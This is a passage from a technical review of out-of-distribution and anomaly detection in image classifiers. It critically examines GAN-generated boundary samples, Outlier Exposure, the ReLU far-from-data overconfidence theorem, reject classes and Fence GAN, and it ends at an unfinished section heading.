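The main evidence for using outliers near the data is the toy test from the first section, in which 100 outliers from a square of side 40 removed the classifier's overconfidence near the data and 100 from a square of side 100 did not. The larger square has 6.25 times the area, so its outliers were 6.25 times as sparse. Lee and colleagues expect that enough extra points in the larger square would give the same result, so the advantage they claim for nearby outliers is that fewer are needed.

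In two dimensions, the larger box would need 625 points to match the density of 100 points in the smaller one. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, with the same ratio of side lengths, it would need about $10^{312}$ times as many points as the smaller box. This is a good reason not to scatter outliers at random, but it does little to support using the smaller box, since 100 points would be far too few to fill that either.

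The method also depends on outliers near the data affecting predictions farther away, as they did in the toy test. But Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) found in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that inputs far from the data can still get confident predictions.

Training an SVHN classifier with real photographs as outliers improved detection more than training it with synthetic data such as noise. Lee and colleagues take this as further evidence for sampling close to the data. But photographs of bedrooms and churches are not obviously close to SVHN's house numbers, and they also differ from noise in realism and variety.

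### Low confidence is not low density

The KL term steers the generator to the support boundary only if low confidence means low density. Lee and colleagues assume that it roughly does, and write

$$P_{\text{in}}(x) \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big).$$

The two Gaussian clouds from the first section provide a check on this formula. At the centre of class B, a perfect classifier has a KL divergence of 24.3, so the right-hand side is about 36 billion. The right-hand side has the same value 40 units above that centre, although the true density there is about $10^{347}$ times lower. A generator following the formula would avoid that point as strongly as the centre of class B.

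The opposite error occurs where classes overlap, because low confidence there marks a class boundary inside the normal data. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 satisfies both parts of the generator's loss, because it looks like real handwriting and leaves the classifier undecided. Training the classifier on this digit as an outlier only reinforces uncertainty that was already correct, and does not move the support boundary.

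Lee and colleagues tested the generator on two simple datasets. On a mixture of two Gaussians, its samples lay around the edges of the two clusters, while those of an ordinary GAN covered the dense parts. However, the classifier in this test had already been trained on outliers from a surrounding box. On MNIST, the generator's samples looked less like digits than those of an ordinary GAN, but some were still new digit-like images. Vernekar and colleagues also point out that a generator searching for inputs on which the classifier is undecided will not necessarily trace the support boundary. Treating the classifier's indecision as a sign of low density is a heuristic that becomes accurate only once the classifier is already undecided outside the data, which is the goal of the training.

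### Results on images

For the main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained VGGNet, a 13-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The unfamiliar test images included TinyImageNet, with 10,000 photographs in 200 classes, and LSUN, with 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene, all shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They compared ordinary training with the confidence loss on real outliers and with the joint objective. The real outliers were SVHN images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN classifier. The figures are TNR at 95% TPR, using the maximum softmax probability as the score:

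| ID data | OOD test data | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% (same dataset as the outliers) | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% (same dataset as the outliers) | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
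| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

Generated outliers improved detection in every row, and accuracy on the known classes hardly changed (from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.82% to 93.81% on SVHN). But the CIFAR-10 classifier still missed about 61% of the LSUN photographs.

When the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with real house-number images from SVHN as outliers, it learned to detect them almost perfectly but caught fewer TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs than a classifier trained without outliers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to SVHN covering too little of the range of outliers the classifier might encounter. For the SVHN classifier, training on real photographs as outliers worked slightly better than training on generated samples.

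Adding a reject class made the overfitting worse. A CIFAR-10 classifier with an eleventh class, trained with SVHN as the outliers, detected 99.6% of SVHN test images but 0.0% of TinyImageNet and LSUN images. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.05, which means it nearly always gave a TinyImageNet image a lower reject probability than a CIFAR-10 image.

Samples from an ordinary GAN also helped in many of the tests, perhaps because an imperfect generator places some samples near the edge, but the modified GAN did better every time. Lee and colleagues also tried a term that penalises similar images within a batch, one of the substitutes for entropy that Dai and colleagues had used. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised TNR on LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered it on SVHN from 25.4% to 13.2%, no better than ordinary training, so the more varied samples evidently still did not cover every direction.

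### The baseline and the tuning

These gains are measured against a very weak baseline. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 80.14%, and its AUROC on the three sets of real images was between 0.40 and 0.47, which is worse than random guessing. Low accuracy does not fully explain this, since AlexNet was less accurate but had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71 on the same tests.

Overconfidence may explain more. VGGNet's calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 18.45 percentage points. If the classifier was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on normal test images was close to 99%, which leaves little room for the maximum softmax probability to differ between images. The joint objective reduced the error to 14.62 points.

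Lee and colleagues also used the test anomalies for tuning. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, used them to choose among 21 values of $\beta$, two batch sizes and three learning rates, and reported the best test result. The GAN itself trained only on ID data, but the tuning relied on a sample of the anomalies to be detected, which a real system does not have. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) raise this point in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and avoid such tuning in their experiments.

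In their results, the baseline, maximum softmax probability, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LSUN and 0.92 on SVHN with a wide residual network, a stronger type of network that had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. VGGNet with the joint objective reached 0.75 and 0.67. The two papers may have prepared the images differently, but a better ordinary classifier seems to have improved detection more than the generated outliers did.

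### Looking for confident mistakes

In the joint objective, the generator and the classifier both minimise the KL term. The generator therefore learns to produce images for which the classifier's predictions are already nearly uniform, and the classifier learns least from these. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) keeps the same three groups of terms but trains the generator to maximise the loss. The generator then learns to produce images that the classifier labels confidently and the discriminator identifies as generated, and the classifier is trained to give nearly uniform predictions on them.

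This stops the generator and classifier from cooperating, but the generator now cooperates with the discriminator instead. Both do better when generated samples are easy to recognise, so nothing in the loss keeps the samples near the data. Sricharan and Srivastava see this as an advantage because the samples can cover much more of the space than the edge of the data. However, the method no longer generates boundary samples in the sense used here, and it has to search an enormous space.

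The classifier minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta)$, but the generator maximises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$, which cannot exceed $\log K$. The classifier keeps the original divergence because it gives stronger gradients. When one class has probability 0.9991 and the other nine have 0.0001 each, the gradient with respect to the top logit is 0.90 for the original divergence and only 0.008 for the reverse, so a classifier trained on the reverse would barely respond to its most confident mistakes.

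Sricharan and Srivastava tested the method on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, with pictures of clothing as the anomalies. The generated images looked like well-formed pieces of characters, whereas those from Lee's method looked like whole characters. Detection was clearly better than with Lee's method and close to that of a classifier trained on the clothing pictures themselves. They also tested the method with VGGNet on CIFAR-10, using SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN as anomalies. It beat Lee's method on every measure, and its AUROC was about 12% higher on average.

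The evidence is thin because this short paper gives most of its results only as charts and does not mention repeated runs. Clothing is also easy to distinguish from handwriting using simple image statistics. In the original paper, Lee's method had an average AUROC of 0.71 on the three CIFAR-10 tests. If it performed the same here, a 12% gain would raise its AUROC to about 0.80, still below that of the plain wide residual network.

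### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the generator and trained on a large, varied collection of real data instead. Their method, Outlier Exposure, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{OE}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $P_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier collection and $H$ is the cross-entropy. This cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the constant $\log K$, so the gradients are the same as those of the confidence loss. The two methods differ only in where the outliers come from.

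For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. They then trained an existing classifier for ten more epochs on normal images and outliers together. To choose $\lambda$, they made artificial anomalies from the normal images, for example by shuffling patches or averaging two pictures.

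Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. At the threshold that caught 95% of anomalies, the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 9.5% of normal images, down from 34.9%. Classification error increased only from 5.16% to 5.27%. The method also worked for text, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested Lee's GAN directly. They ran the published code with its default settings on a wide residual network, and used one model for all the anomaly datasets. The GAN raised average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.693 for CIFAR-100. Training those networks further on real outliers raised it to 0.972 and 0.779. At 95% detection, the GAN increased false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, and real outliers then reduced them to 11.8%. Without tuning on the test anomalies, then, the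 generated samples lost most of their benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the GAN on larger photographs or on text, because it could not generate them reliably.

Later comparisons have been mostly unfavourable to the GAN. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the GAN approach in object detection, where a network locates and labels each object in a photograph. For a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, GAN outliers reduced the share of unfamiliar MS-COCO objects missed from 71% to 61%, though AUROC stayed at about 0.84. The paper's own method, which samples outliers among the classifier's internal features instead of generating images, missed 48%.

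In image classification, training with GAN-generated outliers gave worse detection than using no outliers. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for the GAN on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.76 for the plain maximum softmax probability. On 100 classes of larger ImageNet photographs, the figures were 0.67 and 0.90. Accuracy on the known classes also fell, from 79% to 70% on CIFAR-100 and from 88% to 80% on ImageNet. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same GAN figures to the second decimal, so it is not an independent check. Its own method, which generates outliers with a diffusion model, reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on CIFAR-100.

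Real outliers need variety as well as realism. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the rarity of anomalies, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. With enough variety, 50,000 images worked nearly as well as the full collection. Normal images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern. These results fit the failure of SVHN in Lee's experiment, where the classifier learned from ten kinds of digit to recognise digits and little else.

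The outliers' closeness to the training data mattered less than Lee and colleagues had supposed. Training an SVHN classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers also made it better at detecting emojis, which resemble neither house numbers nor natural scenes. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise. In the text experiments, however, outliers too unlike the normal data let the network rely on superficial cues.

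Outlier Exposure requires someone to collect outliers and remove anything that belongs to the known classes, which *VOS* describes as costly and sometimes infeasible. A large web collection also probably contains scenes much like those in the test sets, so the classifier may have trained on the same kinds of image it was tested on, though not on the test images themselves. The gains were also smallest for near-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies, AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, with 69 other kinds as the anomalies, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631. Well-placed boundary samples ought to help most with inputs this close to the normal data.

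## A test of whether boundary samples protect the rest of the input space

Lee and colleagues expected the low confidence learned near the data to spread to inputs farther away. Vernekar and colleagues tested this in two dimensions, where a plot can show the whole input space, and found that the low confidence often does not spread. They explained the failure with a theorem about ReLU networks and recommended a reject class instead of the confidence loss.

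### Why confidence rises far from the data

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this property to prove that confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost every direction.

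The proof follows a ray from the origin through an input $x$, that is, the points $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. In that region the logit of class $r$ is $\alpha\langle v_r, x\rangle + a_r$, a straight line in $\alpha$. If class $k$ has the steepest line, its probability is

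$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{\alpha\langle v_r - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_r - a_k}}.$$

Every $\langle v_r - v_k, x\rangle$ is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1. For example, if two classes have logits $2x$ and $x$, the confidence is 0.73 at $x = 1$ and 0.99995 at $x = 10$.

The only exception is a tie for the steepest line. A tie throughout a region requires two classes to have identical weights there, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) still treats the result as established, but notes that it concerns ReLU networks specifically.

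The theorem is a problem for the confidence loss, which trains the classifier to give equal logits on the boundary samples. To stay undecided farther out, the classifier also needs the logits to have equal slopes there. Suppose the logit of class A exceeds that of class B by 5 at the centre of A's data, and training reduces the difference to 0 at a boundary sample three units out. If the difference keeps falling along the same straight line, B's logit is higher by 5 at six units, and the classifier is 99.3% confident in the wrong class. To avoid this, the slopes of the logits have to change at the boundary so that the two run parallel beyond it.

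The theorem still applies with a reject class, but the reject class can have the highest logit far from the data. Suppose its logit is 5 below A's at the centre and 5 above at the boundary sample. If this linear trend continues, it is 15 above at six units, which favours rejection. The reject class needs only the steepest slope, not an exact tie. However, the logits can change slope anywhere beyond the last training sample, and Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the reject class will win in every direction.

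### The two-dimensional experiment

Vernekar and colleagues drew two classes from circular Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They counted every point more than 3 standard deviations from both centres as OOD, and tested on points spread evenly over the square from −50 to 50 on each axis. The two in-distribution discs hold about 99% of the data but cover less than 0.6% of the square. The classifier had two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units, as in Lee's toy test.

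In the first comparison, the training outliers lay close to the two classes. The classifier with the confidence loss still assigned high confidence to many points far from the data, so no confidence threshold could separate them from normal points. The classifier with a reject class rejected the distant points. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid units also gave similar results, although fewer distant points received high confidence because the output of a sigmoid unit is bounded.

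In the second comparison, the training outliers covered the whole square outside the discs. Both classifiers then separated normal points from outliers, and neither was clearly better. The reject class therefore has an advantage only when the outliers stay near the data, as boundary samples do.

These results do not contradict the original toy test, in which Lee and colleagues scattered outliers over a square of side 40. Those outliers reached well beyond the edge of the data and may have set the slopes over a wider area. Vernekar and colleagues report only plots, without error rates or repeated runs, so their experiment shows that the effect can fail to spread but not how often.

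Experiments on images also suggest that low confidence spreads unevenly. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on smoothed noise images. Its average confidence on such noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and on SVHN it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. But it hardly changed on CIFAR-100 photographs, going from 0.764 to 0.761. Because noise is far from the data, this experiment tests whether low confidence spreads toward the data, whereas with boundary samples it would have to spread away from the data. It still shows that a classifier can learn to have low confidence in one part of the input space while keeping high confidence in another.

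### The GAN covers only part of the boundary

The first comparison used hand-placed outliers. When Vernekar and colleagues trained Lee's GAN and classifier together on two-dimensional data, the generated samples landed close to the classes but covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. They also lacked variety and did little to improve detection. A similar test on patches of a sphere in three dimensions gave the same result.

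Pre-training hid this problem in Lee and colleagues' own test on two Gaussian clusters. They first trained the classifier on outliers from the square between −10 and 10 on each axis, then kept it fixed while the generator trained, so the generator only had to find places that these outliers had already marked. For their MNIST test, they pre-trained the classifier on Gaussian noise.

Without pre-training, the classifier becomes uncertain mainly where the generator has already placed samples, so the KL term encourages the generator to keep sampling there instead of covering the rest of the boundary. Vernekar and colleagues infer that coverage would be even harder in higher dimensions, which is plausible, but they do not measure it.

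### Can an image be that far away?

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values have a fixed range. If they run from 0 to 1, no two MNIST images can be more than 28 units apart. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested how much it matters by multiplying images of uniform noise by a growing factor until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, so most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the allowed range.

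They then moved these values back into the valid range. At a factor of 8, this turns about seven-eighths of the pixels fully white. The ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem does not apply to these inputs, but the problem it describes still occurs.

Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence with a stronger form of training, which searched for the most confident image within 0.3 per pixel of a noise image and penalised confidence there, rather than only on the noise image itself. The share of overconfident predictions in the same test fell to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0.0% for MNIST, but remained at 50.2% for SVHN. Multiplying an image by a large enough factor, which took it outside the valid pixel range, still restored high confidence, as the theorem implies.

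*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a more favourable pattern across eight datasets of images and text. Predictions tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, this constant was close to the class frequencies in the training set, so the prediction is undecided if the classes are equally common. The later layers responded more weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so the network's fixed bias terms dominated the output.

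This suggests that the two-dimensional plots exaggerate the danger for typical photographs, but most of the test inputs were altered versions of known classes, such as sketches of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately changed to mislead the network. The results do not refute the theorem, because unfamiliar images are not ordinary images multiplied by an ever larger factor.

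### Reject class or confidence loss?

Lee and colleagues had already tried a reject class and found it much worse than the confidence loss. Vernekar and colleagues suggest this may be because the generated samples followed the boundary poorly. But Lee and colleagues used real SVHN images as the outliers in that test, so it did not compare the two methods on generated boundary samples.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each loss should teach an ideal classifier. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is normal rather than a training outlier, and $p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ the class probabilities if it is normal. The confidence loss, with normal data and outliers weighted in proportion to their frequency, leads to

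$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K},$$

while the reject class receives probability $1 - q(x)$. With ten classes, a genuine digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 has $q = 1$ and a highest class probability of 0.5. An input that looks exactly like a 4 but has $q = 0.45$ gets 0.505. The confidence loss therefore ranks the real digit as slightly more abnormal, whereas the reject class gives it a probability of 0 and the other input 0.55.

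In practice the difference was small when the training outliers were large collections of varied photographs. Across five dataset combinations, classifiers trained in the same way missed an average of 19.3% of OOD inputs with the reject class and 19.5% with the confidence loss, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also repeated the comparison with SVHN as the only source of outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The reject class detected every SVHN test image but missed every image of uniform noise. On the seven unseen datasets, it missed an average of 54% of images, compared with 64% for the confidence loss, but its average AUROC was lower, at 0.84 against 0.88. These results confirm that a reject class can overfit to a narrow set of outliers, but they do not reproduce the near-total failure that Lee and colleagues reported. Scoring images by the highest known-class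 probability instead of the reject probability raised the average AUROC to 0.90.

A recent test on apple-leaf diseases favours the reject class more strongly. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier on five leaf categories, with 1,600 varied photographs as outliers. On flowers, the unseen images most like leaves, the reject class had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.826 for the confidence loss. However, Shah trained the reject-class network from general-purpose image weights, but for the confidence loss only fine-tuned the existing leaf classifier at a low learning rate. This difference in training may explain as much of the gap as the extra class does. None of these image comparisons used generated boundary samples, so the two-dimensional experiment remains the most direct evidence for combining such samples with a reject class.

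### Boundary samples without a GAN

Six months later, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code and a class label back into an image. The code has 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The decoder's outputs for a class form a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the 784-dimensional pixel space. The method generates outliers both off this surface and on it at the edge of the data.

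For the outliers off the surface:

1. Encode a training image $x$ and compute the decoder's Jacobian $J$, a matrix whose 8 columns give the directions in which the output moves as each number in the code changes.
2. Find the directions perpendicular to all 8 columns. There are 784 − 8 = 776 independent ones.
3. Pick a random unit vector $v$ from these directions and form $\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$, with $\beta$ drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.

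For the outliers on the surface:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the codes of each class.
2. Find the ellipsoid around its mean that contains 95% of the training codes.
3. Draw points evenly from the ellipsoid's surface and decode them into images.

The last stage trains a classifier with a reject class on the normal images and both sets of outliers, using ordinary cross-entropy. The reject class has a weight of 0.1, and its probability is usually the detection score.

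Starting from every training image spreads the first set of outliers much more widely than the GAN did. But one sample per perpendicular direction for each of the 60,000 MNIST images would take about 47 million samples. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few samples per image were enough.

They compared the method with Lee's GAN and with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The figures are FPR95, the share of OOD images missed:

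| Normal data | OOD test data | Ordinary classifier | Lee's GAN | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Letters in printed fonts | 83.1% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

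Accuracy on the known classes fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST. The most relevant test of confidence far from the data used random points on a sphere in pixel space, whose radius was the distance from the origin to the farthest normal image. For Fashion-MNIST, Lee's method missed 99.3% of these points and the new method missed 0.6%. This is the best evidence that boundary samples can protect distant parts of a high-dimensional space. However, the new method differs from Lee's in both the source of the outliers and the loss, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

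The method did worse than the ordinary classifier on digits 5–9, which most resemble its normal data. The outliers off the surface may also be too easy to recognise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even $\beta = 1$ changes a typical pixel by only about 0.04, and most of the change is in the background, which is uniformly black in MNIST images. A classifier can learn to detect a slightly uneven background without learning the boundary of the digit data. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem with noisy copies of normal images.

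Vernekar and colleagues also used anomalies from their test sets to help choose the settings, with printed letters for MNIST and handwritten letters for Fashion-MNIST. The table omits those pairs, but its other letter tests are closely related to them. All the experiments used small greyscale images, so they don't show whether an autoencoder could trace the boundary of colour photographs.

### Closing the region by design

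Another solution is to change the classifier so that its confidence must drop on inputs far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built the formula for $p(y \mid x)$ above into the model. They estimated $q(x)$ from two mixtures of 100 Gaussians each, one fitted to normal images and the other to a large collection of varied images. If every Gaussian in the second mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the first, the second density dominates far from the data, so $q(x)$ tends to zero and every class probability tends to $1/K$. In a two-dimensional example, the ordinary network was confident almost everywhere except near the class boundary, whereas the modified one was confident only around the data.

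Gaussian mixtures describe complex images poorly, so this guarantee is of little use for inputs close to the data. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) therefore estimates $q(x)$ with a separate ReLU network whose final-layer weights are all negative. The units feeding that layer never output negative values, so the logit for "normal" can only fall as their outputs grow. With ten classes and $q(x) = 0.05$, the final confidence cannot exceed 14.5%, however confident the classifier is. The change barely reduces accuracy.

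A density model on a network's internal features can also work. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to changes, relies on a theorem that the density tends to zero along almost every ray if the network's linear map in each region has independent rows. Without that condition, the features can stay the same while the input moves farther and farther from the data.

These guarantees bound the accepted region, but it can still include inputs unlike the training data. A photograph of a deer has pixel values in the normal range and may be well within the distance at which confidence has to fall. Both of Meinke's methods still train on real outlier images to detect such inputs.

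## Fence GAN: a generator that surrounds the normal data

The confidence loss and the reject class both need training data with class labels. When only unlabelled normal data are available, the GAN itself has to serve as the detector. The survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) still describes two ways to do this. One measures how badly the generator reproduces an input, and the other uses the discriminator's output. Early GAN detectors relied mainly on reproduction because their discriminators were poor detectors. In *Fence GAN*, Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019) changed the training so that the discriminator's output alone would serve as the anomaly score.

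### Scoring by reconstruction

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN, an ordinary GAN trained on a million small patches of retinal scans from healthy people. To score a new patch $x$, AnoGAN starts from random noise $z$ and adjusts it over 500 gradient steps until $G(z)$ is as close to $x$ as it can get. The score is the difference that remains:

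$$A(x) = 0.9\sum |x - G(z)| + 0.1\sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares features $f$ from an inner layer of the discriminator. A generator trained only on healthy tissue should be unable to reproduce a diseased patch.

On patches from 20 new scans, half of them with fluid in the retina, this score had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the discriminator's own output. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, AnoGAN caught 73% of the patches with fluid and the discriminator 51%.

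The search through noise space is slow. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with an encoder, a third network that maps an image directly to a noise vector. The discriminator receives an image paired with a noise vector and learns to tell whether the pair came from the encoder or the generator. To fool the discriminator, the encoder has to learn to invert the generator. On MNIST, the average time per batch fell from 6.7 seconds to 8 milliseconds.

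*GANomaly* (Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2018) uses a generator that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A second encoder compresses the rebuilt image, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two codes rather than between pixels. On X-ray images of baggage, the AUROC was 0.75 for guns but only 0.52 for knives. Akcay and colleagues attribute the lower result for knives to their simple shape.

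Reconstruction scoring depends on the network reproducing anomalies poorly, but sometimes it reproduces them well. GANomaly could redraw the digit 2 even when its training set contained no 2s, although the codes still differed enough to be useful. When Schlegl and colleagues replaced AnoGAN's generator with an autoencoder, the autoencoder adapted too well to diseased patches, and the AUROC fell to 0.73.

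A discriminator score avoids this problem and needs only one pass through one network. But when an ordinary GAN trains successfully, its discriminator outputs one half on all normal data. Ngo and colleagues suggest that earlier discriminators failed because the training objective did not train them to enclose the normal data.

### MinLGAN: an earlier attempt

Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already tried to repair the discriminator. They describe how its boundary changes during training. At first the generated samples are almost random, so the boundary lies far from the normal data. It tightens as the samples approach, and then degenerates once they match the data. Their method, MinLGAN, tries to stop the generator before it gets there:

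$$\min_G \; \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z} f(G(z)) \big\rVert - a\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde q)$$

The first term is feature matching, which keeps the samples near the data. The second penalizes high values of $\tilde q$ where normal data are common, where $\tilde q$ is the density of the generated samples after adding a little noise. Because $\tilde q$ has no direct formula, training uses an approximation. An encoder estimates a noise input for which the generator's output resembles a real image, and the generator update then moves that output away from the image.

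The new term had a small effect. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, MinLGAN's average AUROC was 0.657, compared with 0.647 for an ordinary GAN's discriminator, and it did worse on three of the ten classes. Averaging several independently trained discriminators, with outputs scaled to a common range, raised the figure to 0.687. Wang and colleagues did not average ordinary discriminators in the same way, so the extra gain may have nothing to do with the new term. They also used a held-out set to decide when to stop training, which presumably contained anomalies, since an AUROC cannot be computed without them.

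### Three changes to the loss

Fence GAN keeps the two networks of an ordinary GAN and changes only their losses. The generator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_z \log\big|\alpha - D(G(z))\big| + \frac{\beta}{\mathbb{E}_z \lVert G(z) - \mu \rVert}$$

and the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \log D(x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_z \log(1 - D(G(z))).$$

The first term of the generator's loss, the encirclement loss, trains the generator to produce samples with a discriminator score of $\alpha$, a target between 0 and 1, instead of the usual 1. It penalises samples inside the normal data, which should score above $\alpha$, and samples far outside, which should score below it. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary loss.

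A generator could satisfy this term by placing every sample at one spot on the boundary. The dispersion loss, with weight $\beta$, therefore rewards a large average distance between the samples and their centre $\mu$.

The discriminator weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes errors on generated samples count less in the loss than errors on real data. Without it, a discriminator trained on generated samples close to the boundary might learn to reject some normal data too.

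Ngo and colleagues compare their generator's aim to that of Dai and colleagues' complement generator, which also avoids the data. Unlike that method, Fence GAN needs no separate density model. Each training round updates the generator once, then the discriminator once. Ngo and colleagues' released code also pretrains for 15 epochs on the image datasets, a step missing from the paper.

### What "on the fence" means

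Let $p$ and $q$ again be the densities of the normal data and the generated samples. The weight $\gamma$ multiplies $q$ in the discriminator's loss, so the optimal discriminator changes from $p/(p + q)$ to

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \gamma\, q(x)}.$$

A sample is on the fence when this equals $\alpha$, which happens where

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

For MNIST, Ngo and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1, so the fence lies where generated samples are 90 times as dense as normal data. For CIFAR-10 they set both to 0.5, which gives a ratio of 2. In both cases the fence's position depends on where the generator puts its samples, so the fence is not a density contour of the normal data.

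The ratio also determines how much normal data the fence must contain. Suppose the discriminator is optimal and every generated sample scores exactly $\alpha$. With the MNIST settings, $q$ is then 90 times $p$ throughout the region the generator covers. Since $q$ integrates to 1 over that region, $p$ integrates to 1/90, so the region holds about 1.1% of the normal data. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the region holds half of the normal data.

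In a round two-dimensional Gaussian, the outermost 1.1% of the data starts 3.0 standard deviations from the centre, which is a reasonable place for a fence. The outermost half starts at 1.2 standard deviations, well inside the bulk. Any region with the right ratio satisfies the encirclement loss equally well, so the generator need not choose the outermost part. Real networks will not reach this ideal solution, but the CIFAR-10 settings do not target the edge of the data.

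### Problems with the two generator terms

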